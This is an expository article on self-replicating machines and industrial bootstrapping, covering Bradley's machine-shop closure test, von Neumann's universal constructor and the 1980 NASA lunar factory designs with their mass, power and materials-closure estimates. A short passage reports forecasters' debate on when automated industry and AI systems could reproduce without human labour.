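# How small a starting toolkit can grow into a full industrial base: self-replicating machines and industrial bootstrapping

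## The question and the ideas it rests on

A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a set of machines, that builds working copies of itself. Industrial bootstrapping is the growth of a full industry from a small stock of tools, in which simple tools make better ones until the whole range exists. Both raise the practical question of how little equipment could start an industry that can maintain and enlarge itself without further deliveries from outside. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a summer study that NASA held in 1980, listed the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" as unknown. An ordinary machine shop illustrates why this minimum is so hard to determine.

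### A shop that makes a shop

A machine shop cuts metal to exact shapes. Its lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool to make round parts, such as shafts and screws. Its jig borer drills holes in precise positions, and its milling machine passes metal under a rotating cutter to make flat surfaces and grooves. A lathe contains shafts, screws, holes and flat surfaces, so a lathe alone is poorly suited to making another lathe, but the three machines together come close to making one.

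Bradley (1980), a consultant at NASA headquarters, turned this into a test in *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System*. He was answering a member of the agency's advisory council who wanted to know why nobody simply programmed a lathe to reproduce itself. The test is to take apart every machine in the shop, list the parts, and check for each part whether some machine in the shop can make it. If every part can be made, the shop can copy itself, provided that somebody operates it properly.

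Bradley had in mind the Sprout-Waldron Company, which built farm and paper-mill machinery in Muncy, a somewhat remote town in Pennsylvania. He had gone there looking for a machine that could press crop waste into fuel pellets, and found a machine shop, a foundry, a woodworking shop, an assembly hall, a design office, and a toolroom that kept all the other machines in repair. He thought the complex could duplicate itself with human help, except possibly for the foundry. This was a knowledgeable visitor's impression, and he reports no trial of it. Hobbyists' work gives the idea some support. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) point to home builders who have made a lathe, a drill press, and a milling machine from simpler tools.

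But a "properly operated" shop depends on supplies and labor from outside. A modern version needs steel, electricity, computer chips and a machinist.

The steel arrives as rods, strips and plates. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis of how fast existing industry could reproduce itself, traces steel back to iron ore, coal and electricity, and the machinery that handles them back to more steel, along with electronics and plastics. Even a modest foundry needs furnace linings that withstand great heat, which Bradley counted as a special problem.

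Electricity normally comes from a grid, but a shop on its own would need a power source it could enlarge as it grew. Its parts list would therefore have to include generators and wiring.

Chips are even harder to make. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer's remark that producing a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment. That equipment depends on a further supply chain, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI development, describes as running from mines for unusually pure quartz, through silicon wafers, to the lithography machines that lay down the circuits.

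The shop also depends on a machinist, whom other people fed, housed and taught, and who has a feel for the work that no manual contains. Bradley proposed to replace the operators with what he called factons, computer-controlled mobile manipulators that would carry work between machines and assemble the finished parts. The shop could make most of a facton but not its chips and memory, so replacing the machinist means the shop must be supplied with more chips.

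Each of these answers brings in new machines, and every new machine has its own parts list. The chain does end eventually. An engineer named Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, observed that all the factories in the United States, taken together, can evidently produce more factories, since that is how the existing ones were made. American factories buy a good deal from abroad, so the argument is safest when applied to the whole world's industry. Some critics object that an economy also includes people, whom factories do not produce. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that produces all of its own structure counts as self-replicating no matter who controls it. That is a reasonable definition, but it leaves open whether machines could manage without people.

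A set of machines that can make itself with human operators already exists, and it is at most as large as the world economy. Bradley's shop is tiny by comparison, but it can't supply four of the kinds of input it needs. The smallest starting set that would work is somewhere between the two in size.

### The basic terms

For the shop, *self-replication* means only that there are two shops at the end and the new one can do the same again. The shop still needs material to work with, as living things do. John Kemeny, a mathematician cited by Freitas and Gilbreath, noted that an organism makes another like itself out of the inert matter around it. Bradley pointed out that the shop would need only a vanishingly small part of its capabilities to copy itself, so he thought a much simpler shop might do. He imagined a single machine that could turn, mill and drill, with a small furnace and a grinding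 wheel beside it for its cutting tools.

A *seed* is the starting set of machines, materials and instructions from which the rest is made. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (Gitik, 2018) defines a seed of a robot colony as a subset of the colony that can manufacture the whole colony. Bradley's all-purpose machine would be a seed of the ordinary shop if it could build a proper lathe, jig borer and milling machine.

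A set of machines has *closure* if it can make everything it consists of. Full closure, called *capability closure*, also requires the system to produce every capability it needs to maintain and copy itself, given only natural resources. Engineers check this separately for materials, parts, energy and information, and the shop does fairly well only on parts. A plant can make every part of its product while making hardly any of itself. Henry Ford's River Rouge works outside Detroit turned ore, coal and rubber into finished cars, and Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in making automobiles, but it produced cars, not copies of itself. A closed system still draws in ore and sunlight, but it needs no goods manufactured elsewhere.

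A replicating system's *vitamins* are the things it cannot make and must be given. The word comes from nutrition. Humans can reproduce but must get vitamin C from food, while most other vertebrates make their own. For the shop, the chips are the obvious vitamin, and abrasives and electric motors may be others.

The shop is *bootstrapping* whenever it makes a cutting tool. Soft carbon steel is easy to shape, so the machine cuts a tool from it, the furnace hardens the tool, and the hardened tool then cuts the next piece of soft steel. Bradley expected the same process to work on a larger scale. The shop would build an optical shop, then one for hydraulic equipment, and eventually perhaps one for integrated circuits, after which chips would no longer be a vitamin that had to come from outside.

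*Doubling time* is the time a self-expanding system needs to double its productive capacity. If every shop takes a year to build another, one shop becomes two after one year, four after two, and 1,024 after ten. Freitas and Merkle quote a plan for space industry based on repeated doubling. It began with less than fifty tons of equipment, split between the Moon and a site in space, and after seven doublings it would process about 100,000 tons of lunar material a year. Seven doublings multiply the starting equipment by 128, to 6,400 tons at most, so the plan also assumed that each ton of equipment could process about sixteen tons of material a year.

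As the number of shops grows exponentially, so does the demand for vitamins. If every shop needs one kilogram of chips, somebody has to deliver half a ton of them in the last of those ten years. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) makes this point about the Moon. Leaving chip-making out of the seed makes the seed far lighter. But within a few decades, the lunar industry would need so many chips that even tiny ones would cost too much to launch, and it would need its own lithography machines. A seed can therefore work very well in its early years and still not lead to a closed industry, if it never becomes able to make its own vitamins.

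### Seed, closed system and surroundings

Much of the disagreement about how small a self-replicating industry could be comes from confusing three quantities. The first is the size of the seed, which is what someone must supply at the start. The second is the size of the smallest closed system the seed must grow into before deliveries can stop. The third is the richness of the surroundings, which includes everything the system can use without having to make it.

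The seed can be much smaller than the closed system. The NASA study's 100-ton seed would land on the Moon and develop into a larger system, and only that larger system had to be able to perform every function that replication needs. The 2016 paper on space industry went further, proposing to send only a small and primitive set of machines, from which a more sophisticated industry would develop in stages. This plan reduces launch weight but takes longer, because the early stages only build the later ones. Gitik notes that a set of machines that can replicate itself is always a seed of itself, and may be its own only seed. Whether a lighter seed exists depends on the particular machines and on what they can make from which inputs.

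The surroundings matter even more, yet discussions of seed size often leave them out. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a robot that only has to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. The example illustrates a warning by the mathematician John von Neumann that replication becomes trivial if the available parts are complex enough. The robot has, in a sense, made another robot, but the surroundings include the factory that built the rest of the second robot. Von Neumann also saw no use in the opposite extreme, an account of where every atom goes, because it would contain too much detail. Anyone who asks about self-replication has to choose a level in between and say which parts or materials the machine is given.

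The NASA team's ladder of development goals shows what the choice involves. Near the bottom is a system that copies itself from ready-made parts and subassemblies. Higher up, the system gets only feedstock such as metal bar, and after that only raw materials. Higher still, it may use only lunar materials and processes that work on the Moon. At the top is a seed that could grow into a general-purpose factory on any planet. Whenever a step removes a supply, the system needs more machinery to make what it used to be given.

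According to the NASA study, closure in materials depends on both a machine's design and the soil that supplies it. In the study's table, average soil on the dark lunar plains contains 13.2 percent iron, but only 104 parts per million carbon and 14.4 parts per million copper. Even with perfect extraction, making one kilogram of tool steel with one percent carbon there would take about 7.5 kilograms of soil for the iron and nearly 100 for the carbon. A kilogram of copper for motor windings would take about 70 tons. In Pennsylvania, the shop could order the copper from a supplier. On the Moon, the smallest closed system built around the same machines would have to include a mining operation or a redesigned motor.

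Operators and distant suppliers are also part of the surroundings. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) defines seed mass as the least mass of a factory that can produce everything needed for growth, but astronauts or remote operators run the proposed factory, and most of its complicated machinery comes from Earth. The NASA seed of 100 tons was supposed to rely on local resources alone. A much smaller seed for the guided factory would not show that the NASA team had overestimated, because the NASA seed would have to make machinery that the guided factory imports.

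A figure for the size of a seed, or starting toolkit, is meaningful only if we know what materials are in the ground, what arrives from elsewhere, and who or what runs the machines.

### Who has asked the question

People have asked the question for different reasons. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote about self-replicating machines in the nineteenth century, but *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), which includes a short history of the idea, credits von Neumann with the first scientific treatment. Von Neumann wanted to know what logical organisation lets anything reproduce, and his answer was the universal constructor, a machine that can build any machine in a given class from a description and a supply of parts. Planners of lunar industry, including von Tiesenhausen and Darbro in *Self-replicating systems*, a 1980 NASA engineering study, wanted to launch less from Earth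 because every ton is expensive. A factory that could grow from a small one would save most of the freight. Makers of low-cost tools want machines that people can build and copy without much money, and Freitas and Merkle mention one hobbyist, Doug Goncz, who evidently sold a self-reproducing machine tool for $300 in 1997. Since about 2025, people forecasting what an AI system could build without starting with factories or robots of its own have also taken up the question. *the industrial explosion*, an essay on automated industry, estimates that robot factories using present physical technology could copy themselves about once a year, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to reach a similar doubling time for a fully automated economy. Both figures describe growth once automated factories exist. Cotra asks when AI systems, together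 with their chips, power plants and robots, could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed by decades, partly over how much of the world economy such a system would have to contain. Lee argued that if even one essential material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody or something has to be at that mine to do the work.

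## Von Neumann's universal constructor

Any estimate of seed size assumes that a machine can build another machine as complicated as itself. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, von Neumann designed such a machine on paper. He started from a conflict between living things and a simple argument that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. According to the argument, a machine must contain a full description of what it builds, as well as the equipment that interprets the description and does the work, so it contains more than its product. Machine tools fit this pattern, since a lathe is more complicated than the shafts it turns. But living things have offspring as complicated as they are, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more so.

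### A machine in four pieces

Von Neumann modeled his constructor on the universal computing machine of the English logician Alan Turing. Turing had shown in the 1930s that one fixed computing machine can do the work of any other if given a tape describing that machine. The machine it imitates can even be larger, because a larger machine only needs a longer description. But Turing's machine produces only marks on a tape, and von Neumann wanted one that produces machines.

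His design has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description. The constructor is the universal constructor itself, which builds whatever machine the description specifies. The copier duplicates descriptions without interpreting them, like a device that reads a punched tape and punches an identical one. The controller switches the constructor and the copier on and off. The description is a passive chain of symbols, and in a self-replicating machine it specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller. One cycle of reproduction goes as follows:

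1. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a second constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller starts the copier, which makes another copy of the description.
3. The controller puts this copy into the new machine and releases it.

Both machines now have all four pieces, so both can start again.

The order is not essential. Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a book that his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed after his death, put the copying first. The copier consumes the description and produces two new ones. The constructor uses up one of them as it builds, and the new machine takes the other. Burks's step-by-step account leaves the parent without a description, so it can't reproduce again. If the copier makes three descriptions instead of two, parent and offspring each keep one. With M for the constructor,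 copier and controller together, and φ(M) for the description of M, the cycle is then

M + φ(M) → M + 3φ(M) → 2M + 2φ(M)

### How the description avoids describing itself

This design seems to lead to an infinite regress. The new machine must have a description, so the old description apparently has to include a description of itself, which has to include another, and so on.

The regress never starts, because φ(M) describes only M. The copier gives the new machine its description by duplicating a chain of symbols, and for that it needs only the chain, not a description of the chain. The same description thus serves both as instructions for the constructor and as an object for the copier to duplicate.

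Von Neumann also showed that the definition is not circular. An engineer could first design the constructor, copier and controller to work with any description. The engineer would then write the description φ(M), and attaching it would not change M.

Von Neumann had considered a machine that copies objects directly. It would search an object, list its parts and connections, and build a duplicate. Given itself as the object, it would come close to self-reproduction. But the parts of a machine connect in every direction, and von Neumann thought it would be hard to keep track of which ones had already been searched. A chain is easy to copy because its symbols come in a single order.

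The description can also cover more than M. If it includes the plan of a product F, the machine builds F along with each copy of itself. A random error in the plan of the constructor, copier or controller will usually make the next generation sterile, but an error in the plan of F changes the product. Every later generation then makes the changed product too, because the copier duplicates the altered description. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene and the error to a mutation, though he suspected that real genes hold general cues rather than complete plans. He was writing before anyone knew the structure of DNA. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, in *Who Needs Genomes?*, call his designs "strikingly prescient", but add that the specific benefits of reproducing this way are still an open question.

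### From floating parts to a grid of cells

Von Neumann then had to say what the parts were. Burks calls his early version the kinematic model, because it deals with movement and contact but ignores force and energy. The machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts, from which it builds everything. Burks reconstructed a list of eight kinds of part from the notes and memories of people who heard three lectures in June 1948. Four of them handle signals: one generates pulses, one passes on a pulse from either of two inputs, one responds only when pulses arrive at both inputs together, and one passes on a pulse unless another input blocks it. The other four are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts to zero length when a pulse reaches it, a fusing organ that welds parts together, and a cutting organ that separates them.

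To join two girders, the machine places one muscle between them and another between a girder and the fusing organ. When both muscles contract, the ends of the girders and the tip of the fusing organ meet at one point, and a pulse to the fusing organ welds the girders together. The muscles then return to their original length. To find the parts it needs, the machine tests whatever touches it. A signal-handling part transmits a pulse, a girder doesn't, and a muscle contracts. The description is also made of girders, joined in a long chain with a side piece for each "one" and none for each "zero".

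This model is easy to picture but hard to reason about exactly, because checking it requires following every part through space. Von Neumann wanted to study the logic of construction with less geometry, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that a framework of cells would be easier to treat mathematically.

In the cellular model, space is an endless grid of squares, or cells, and nothing moves. Every cell holds the same simple automaton, which is in one of 29 states and changes state according to a fixed rule and the signals from its four neighbors. A machine is a pattern of states in some region of the grid. It has reproduced when the same pattern appears in another region where all the cells had been blank.

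Of the 29 states, one is blank, 20 are working states, in which a cell carries pulses in one direction or combines pulses from its neighbors, and eight are transitional. When pulses reach a blank cell, it passes through transitional states and settles, after four or five time steps, into one of nine quiet working states, depending on the sequence of pulses. Other pulses turn a working cell back into a blank. By writing and erasing cells, the machine can extend an arm across the grid, create a new cell at the far end, and withdraw the arm. It builds the whole offspring in a quiet condition, then sends in a pulse to start it.

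The description is a row of cells outside the machine's body. The machine reads it through a loop of cells that it can lengthen or shorten, so a machine of fixed size can use a description of any length. Von Neumann required every cell to follow the same rule, which made the construction harder because he could not give any region special rules to help the machine. He regarded his success under this restriction as one of his main results.

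Von Neumann worked on the manuscript from late 1952 into 1953 but never finished it. He also planned a version in continuous space, with equations like those for diffusion, but never wrote it. The cellular construction stopped before the unit that handles the description was complete, and Burks found errors in the design, some requiring considerable redesign. Burks judged all the errors correctable and supplied the missing pieces in a final chapter, so the published proof is partly his.

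Later researchers simplified the model. In 1968 Edgar Codd showed that eight states per cell are enough for a universal constructor. In 1984 Christopher Langton gave up universality to get a much smaller replicator, a loop of 86 cells that only copies itself. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento ran a version of the full machine on a computer in 1994, after adding three states to the original 29.

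### The complexity threshold

Since the four-piece machine can build a machine as complicated as itself, machines are not always limited to making simpler ones. Von Neumann conjectured that the old argument still holds below a certain minimum complexity, but that machines above this minimum can make others that are as complicated as themselves or more so. He measured complexity crudely, by the number of elementary parts. He thought the minimum would be in the millions of parts for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple parts, though he admitted that he had no good estimate.

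Only part of this conjecture has been proved. The self-replicating design shows that some machines are above the threshold. The claim that machines below it can make only simpler ones is extrapolated from ordinary machine tools, and von Neumann acknowledged that the idea would stay vague until somebody defined "complication" properly.

Langton's loop has only 86 cells and reproduces without becoming simpler, which counts against the conjecture but doesn't quite refute it. Langton designed the rules of his grid to suit the loop, so much of the complexity needed for copying is in the surroundings, as it was for the robot that only had to insert a fuse. The loop also can't make anything more complicated than itself. A threshold for bare copying can therefore be far lower than a threshold for open-ended construction, and both depend on what the elementary parts can do. Von Neumann himself said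 that the location of his threshold would depend on how one defined the parts.

A machine above the threshold still needs a longer description to build something more complicated than itself, and the extra information has to come from a designer or from accumulated useful mutations. Von Neumann treated evolution toward more complicated and more efficient machines as a separate question, which he could not fully answer without a clear definition of efficiency.

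### Copying and constructing are different abilities

Von Neumann suggested that a self-reproducing system must also be capable of inheritable mutations. Under a naive definition, a growing crystal would qualify because it produces more crystal with the same structure, but he remarked that nobody wants to count it. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes crystal growth as a trivial kind of self-reproduction. An ordinary crystal has no separate description of its structure that could change and pass the change on.

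A photocopied sheet is a harder case because it can inherit changes. If somebody smudges a copy, later copies of that copy will have the smudge too. But the sheet doesn't build anything. The photocopier makes the copies, and it doesn't make photocopiers. The sheet corresponds to von Neumann's description and the photocopier to his copier, but nothing corresponds to his constructor. The biologist Sydney Brenner drew a similar distinction for genes, writing that the code script contains "only a description of the executive function, not the function itself" (quoted in the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*).

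A universal constructor without its own description has the opposite problem. It could build any machine in its class, but only from a description of that machine, so if it has only the description of a lathe, it builds only lathes. If somebody gives it a description of itself but no copier, it can build another constructor, but the new one has no description, so reproduction stops unless somebody keeps supplying them.

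Some universal constructors can't build themselves, even when given a description of themselves. A constructor is universal only for a particular class of machines, and it may not belong to that class. A printer that can make any plastic shape is universal for plastic shapes, but it can't make its own motor. In a grid like von Neumann's, no constructor can make every possible pattern. Edward Moore proved this in a 1962 paper included in Burks's *Essays on Cellular Automata* (1970). He showed that if different patterns can develop into the same one, there are also patterns that no earlier pattern can produce, known as Garden of Eden patterns.

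A universal constructor doesn't necessarily replicate itself, and Langton's loop replicates itself without being a universal constructor. Von Neumann asked about the two abilities separately. His machine has both because he gave a universal constructor a description of itself and a device to copy that description.

Industry needs something between these extremes. A factory that could make only more factories would be of little use. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, call systems that also produce goods "maker-replicators". But an industry doesn't have to be able to build every conceivable machine. To copy itself, it needs only closure, which Bradley's parts-list test checks.

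### What the proof assumes

Von Neumann and Burks showed that there is no logical obstacle to a machine building a copy of itself, but their models leave out most of the physical obstacles. In the kinematic model, the supply of finished parts is unlimited. In the cellular model, every point of empty space already contains an automaton that can become any component. In both models, nothing wears out, no operation fails, and machines need no energy supply, although von Neumann thought of adding a battery to the kinematic parts list later. He acknowledged that taking the parts as given throws out half of the problem, and "it may be the more important half".

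The absence of errors is a large assumption. If the constructor gets one part in a million wrong, only about 37 percent of the million-part machines it builds will be free of faults. Von Neumann estimated that a computer of his time with 5,000 vacuum tubes, each operating 100,000 times a second, could average seven hours between errors only if each tube failed no more than once in ten trillion operations. He thought real tubes were less reliable than that.

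Redundancy can make failure less likely. Von Neumann considered a machine that makes one error in ten billion operations, working on a problem that takes a trillion. On average it would make 100 errors. If three such machines work in parallel, compare results after every operation and follow the majority, the chance of failure drops to about one in 33 million. But a replicator that corrects its errors this way has more parts to copy, since it needs three machines and some means of comparing them. Von Neumann also pointed out that injured tissue tends to restore itself, while industrial materials mostly don't. He saw no difficulty in principle with self-repairing machines, but a real replicator would have to contain equipment to repair wear, which adds still more parts to copy.

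The theory therefore gives no seed size for real industry. The estimate of "millions" counts working muscles, switches and girders, and nobody can convert it into tons without knowing what equipment would make those parts from ore. It also isn't a proven minimum, since von Neumann stated that he was only proving existence and could not show that his constructions were optimal or his assumptions minimal. He solved the logical core of information closure, which is how a machine can carry complete instructions for building itself and pass them on. He assumed a supply of materials, finished parts and energy. Bradley's shop could not make its own computer chips, but a machine in von Neumann's reservoir would not need to make switches because the reservoir already contains finished ones.

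## What closure means in engineering: the lunar factory studies

The 1980 NASA summer study at the University of Santa Clara in California was the first serious attempt to replace von Neumann's free supply of parts with rock and sunlight. Edward Moore had suggested in 1956 that machines might copy themselves using minerals from the sea, but the NASA team estimated masses, power and growth rates.

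A factory on the Moon will eventually use up the ore around it, wear out or become obsolete, and replacing it would mean sending construction workers. The team's chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), therefore proposed a remotely controlled factory that could build its own replacements. The chapter describes two designs, one for a factory that builds complete copies of itself and one for a factory that grows.

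### A factory that copies itself whole

Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center designed a lunar factory that builds copies of itself. Machines mine lunar soil, and a materials processing plant refines it into stock such as bars, sheets and ingots. A parts production plant turns the stock into parts. Some parts go to a production facility, which assembles them into goods for export. The rest go to what the designers called the universal constructor, which assembles them into another factory.

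The term "universal constructor" comes from von Neumann, but in the lunar factory design it refers to a group of machines. A stationary unit sorts and loads the parts, and mobile units carry them to the new site, assemble them and test the result. The original factory's control system runs both factories until the new factory has its own working control system.

Such a factory might need gigawatts of power. A nuclear plant would be too heavy and too hard to copy, so the design relies on solar cells with 15 percent efficiency, spread over tens of square kilometers. Each factory also makes the solar equipment its copies will need. During the day, it could use spare power to make aluminum, magnesium or calcium fuel, then burn it with oxygen at night.

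The designers also planned how a field of these factories would spread. In one plan, each factory builds three copies at once and then switches to making goods, which gives 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories after three generations. In another, each factory builds its three copies one after the other, which gives 326 factories after nine rounds. If building three copies at once takes three times as long as building one, both plans take the same time. The second produces about eight times as many factories because the first copy can start building while its parent is still building the next.

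### A factory that grows from a seed

Freitas and Zachary (1981) described the other design in *A Self-Replicating, Growing Lunar Factory*. Its 100-ton seed unfolds into a disc 120 meters across.

Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc, bring in the soil, and later fill the pit's inner edge with slag so the factory can expand over it. A chemical sector separates the minerals and extracts elements from them with hydrofluoric acid. A fabrication sector casts parts in basalt, iron and aluminum and finishes the most precise ones with lasers. An assembly sector fits the parts together, and mobile robots add the new machines at the edge of the disc. Solar cells on a canopy three or four meters above the floor supply the power.

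The team estimated how heavy the machinery would have to be, and how much power it would use, to make 100 tons of its own components in one working year:

| Part of the seed | Mass (tons) | Power (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio beacons for navigation | 1.0 | no figure |
| Paving robots | 12.0 | up to 10 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.14–20.4 | 0.3–345 |
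| Assembly, storage and transport | 6.1–7.2 | 56–76 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar canopy | 22.0 | supplies the rest |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 | 470–11,500 |

The team chose the figure of 100 tons before drawing up this budget, partly because four Apollo missions could have carried roughly that much to the Moon. It also lay between Freitas's earlier estimate of 433 tons for the seed of a self-reproducing interstellar probe and other people's estimates of 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that could copy only part of themselves. Another reason was that some equipment was already close to the size below which it stops shrinking in proportion. The smallest practical acid plant would weigh about a ton, and the seed has two of 1.25 tons each.

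The team also chose the replication time of one year beforehand. The budget is a check on whether that time is consistent with a 100-ton seed. On the lowest estimate, 63 tons of machinery would make its own mass in less than eight months. On the highest, 146 tons would take nearly a year and a half. A 100-ton seed that copies itself in a year falls inside that range, though Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude and the design a proof of principle. The items in the lower estimate also add up to 63 tons only without the three tons that the team listed in brackets for making electronics.

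The power supply fits less well. With the Sun overhead, a disc 120 meters across receives about 15 megawatts of sunlight. Solar cells that are 15 percent efficient, as in the other design, would turn that into 2.3 megawatts. This covers the team's nominal need of 1.7 megawatts but only a fifth of the highest estimate, nearly all of which goes to chemical processing. If the processing needed that much, the canopy would have to be five times as large. At the same weight per square meter, it would weigh about 110 tons, more than the whole seed was supposed to weigh.

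The growth schedule starts with a working year for unpacking. After that, if every 100 tons of factory makes another 100 tons each year, the factory has grown to 512 times the seed by the tenth working year and makes 51,200 tons a year. Freitas and Gilbreath give a much more striking figure, about a million tons a year after ten years. It assumes that all existing units work together on the next one. When there are N units, the next takes only 1/N of a year, so the time to reach N units is

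T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For large N, capacity therefore multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of doubling, and reaches 12,367 units in the tenth year. But this requires thousands of units to share the work on a single new one without any loss, which no real construction project could manage.

The team's table counts each of the ten working years as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the long lunar night, so the million tons would take twenty calendar years. Crowding could slow growth further. Two other participants, Taneja and Walsh, calculated that units packed side by side on a surface can multiply exponentially only for as many generations as each unit has sides. After that, the inner units have no free side left, and exponential growth ends unless the factory can move materials through its interior.

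### Four tests and three ways to fail

To decide whether a factory has closure, the team compared what it can produce with what it consists of and uses up. This gives a separate test for each kind of closure:

- Materials closure: can the factory extract every element it needs from the soil, and make every alloy and process chemical?
- Parts closure: does the factory pass Bradley's parts-list test?
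- Energy closure: can it generate enough power, in a form its machines can use, to build a copy of itself?
- Information closure: can it direct all of its own processes without instructions or supervision from outside?

The team measured any shortfall with the Tukey ratio, the mass of outside supplies divided by the total mass the factory needs to replicate. A Tukey ratio of 5 percent means 95 percent closure by mass. Earlier studies had estimated closure of 90 to 96 percent for space factories that made particular products and did not copy themselves.

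A factory has *qualitative closure* if it can make every kind of thing it contains, and *quantitative closure* if it can make enough of each in time. The team divided quantitative closure into making enough and making it fast enough. A factory can have qualitative closure without quantitative closure. Suppose a copy of the factory needs 1,500 shafts within a year. Without a lathe, the factory lacks qualitative closure. With one lathe, it still lacks quantitative closure if the lathe wears out after 1,000 shafts, or if it lasts but turns only two shafts a day.

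The team turned this into a design procedure. The designer goes through eleven functions: assembling machines, assembling their subassemblies, making parts, extracting materials, mining, transport, inspection, storage, repair, computer control and power. For each one, the designer checks whether the factory can do it at all, do enough of it, and do it fast enough. If the factory can't do something, or can't do enough of it, the designer adds machines. If the only problem is speed, the designer can change the machines or allow more time for replication. Once the factory passes every check, the designer goes through it again to remove machinery it can do without. Freitas and Gilbreath thought the procedure would work but found it cumbersome.

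Information closure depended mostly on a forecast. The team estimated that a description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which was within reach of the large computer memories of 1980. But the instructions still had to be written, and the team acknowledged that the seed needed more machine intelligence than existed. They expected it to arrive in two or three decades.

As evidence of progress, Freitas and Zachary cited a computer-controlled set of six machine tools at Ingersoll-Rand that could make about 500 different parts, with three operators and a supervisor on each shift. They also cited a Japanese plant, due to open in late 1980, where robots would make other robots with a planned supervisory staff of 100. If full automation failed, people on Earth could run the lunar factory by remote control. The factory would then still reproduce itself physically, but its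 instructions would come from outside.

### Materials closure, element by element

The team's most exact result concerns materials. For each element n, it calculated an extraction ratio, the mass of lunar soil the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of new factory:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of it that processing recovers. If copper makes up one percent of the factory's mass, the soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, and processing recovers 93 percent of it, the ratio for copper is about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory.

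The factory can extract several elements from the same soil, one after another, so it needs only enough soil for the element with the highest ratio. If it processes less, it still gets enough of the common elements but too little of the scarce ones. At 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, the factory in the example would get six percent of its copper. If copper were the only scarce element, closure would still be 99 percent by mass. A factory can therefore have a high closure ratio by mass and still lack most of the copper that every motor needs.

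The team compared three possible compositions. The first, based on the materials American industry consumed between 1972 and 1976, contained 84 elements. The second contained 28 and was called "demandite", an imaginary substance with the average composition of the nonrenewable resources people use, excluding fuel. The third, the team's estimate for its own factory, contained 18. Full materials closure required 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product for the 84-element composition, 1,631 for the 28-element one, and 45 for the 18-element one.

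A factory that makes 100 tons of itself in a year would have to dig up 4,500 tons of soil at 45 kilograms per kilogram of factory, and nearly 300,000 tons at 2,984. The larger amount would require far more mining and chemical equipment, which the factory would also have to copy. Even at 45 kilograms, most of the soil is needed for scarce elements, since more than 90 percent closure took only 2 to 14 kilograms in all three cases.

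The team reduced the list from 84 elements to 18 by estimating directly what a factory designed for lunar soil would contain, rather than by eliminating elements one at a time. Many of the factory's parts are cast from melted basalt rock, and its wire is aluminum insulated with spun basalt. Aluminum makes up 6.8 percent of the soil, so using it for motor wiring avoids the enormous amount of digging that copper would require.

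The claim of 100 percent closure with 18 elements therefore applies only to materials, and it depends on the estimated composition. For simplicity, the team also assumed 93 percent recovery for every element, whether it makes up 20 percent of the soil or a few parts per billion. The factory would still have to turn the elements into usable materials. Making tool steel from iron and carbon requires a suitable furnace, and the acids that dissolve the soil need replacing as they run out.

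### Why parts closure is harder to show

The team supported closure for parts with an argument rather than a calculation. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro imagined taking apart every machine that exists. The pile would contain a finite number of parts, many of them common types such as shafts, motors and wiring. Making them takes a finite number of operations, and even fewer machines, since one machine can perform several operations. A finite set of machines can therefore make every part of every machine.

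This is true, but it proves very little about a lunar seed. Like Friedman's remark about American factories, it shows only that a closed set exists somewhere within the world's industry, which would be true even if the smallest closed set weighed a billion tons. To show that the 100-ton seed had parts closure, the team would have had to apply Bradley's test to a full inventory of its parts. The design was too coarse for that, because it consisted of subsystems with approximate masses. The estimate for the fabrication sector, which has to make the parts, ran from 137 kilograms to 20.4 tons.

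An inventory would also have grown as the team compiled it, because every machine added to make a missing part has its own parts list. Freitas and Gilbreath write that this growth ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part.

The reason is a simple sum. Suppose that the design starts with P parts, and that each requires on average r new parts that the factory can't yet make. The first round adds rP parts, those add r²P more, and so on:

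total = P (1 + r + r² + r³ + …) = P / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

A design that starts with 10,000 parts grows to 20,000 if r is 0.5, 100,000 if r is 0.9, and a million if r is 0.99. If r stays at one or above, the parts list never stops growing. When r is close to one, small changes in design greatly change the size of the closed factory, so a rough guess at r is almost useless.

In practice r would not stay constant. The first lathe brings in many new parts, but it can then turn shafts for every later machine, so later additions bring in fewer parts that the factory cannot make. The argument from finite numbers implies that r must eventually fall to zero, at the latest when the factory contains every kind of machine on Earth. Without an inventory, though, nobody can tell whether the regress ends anywhere near 100 tons.

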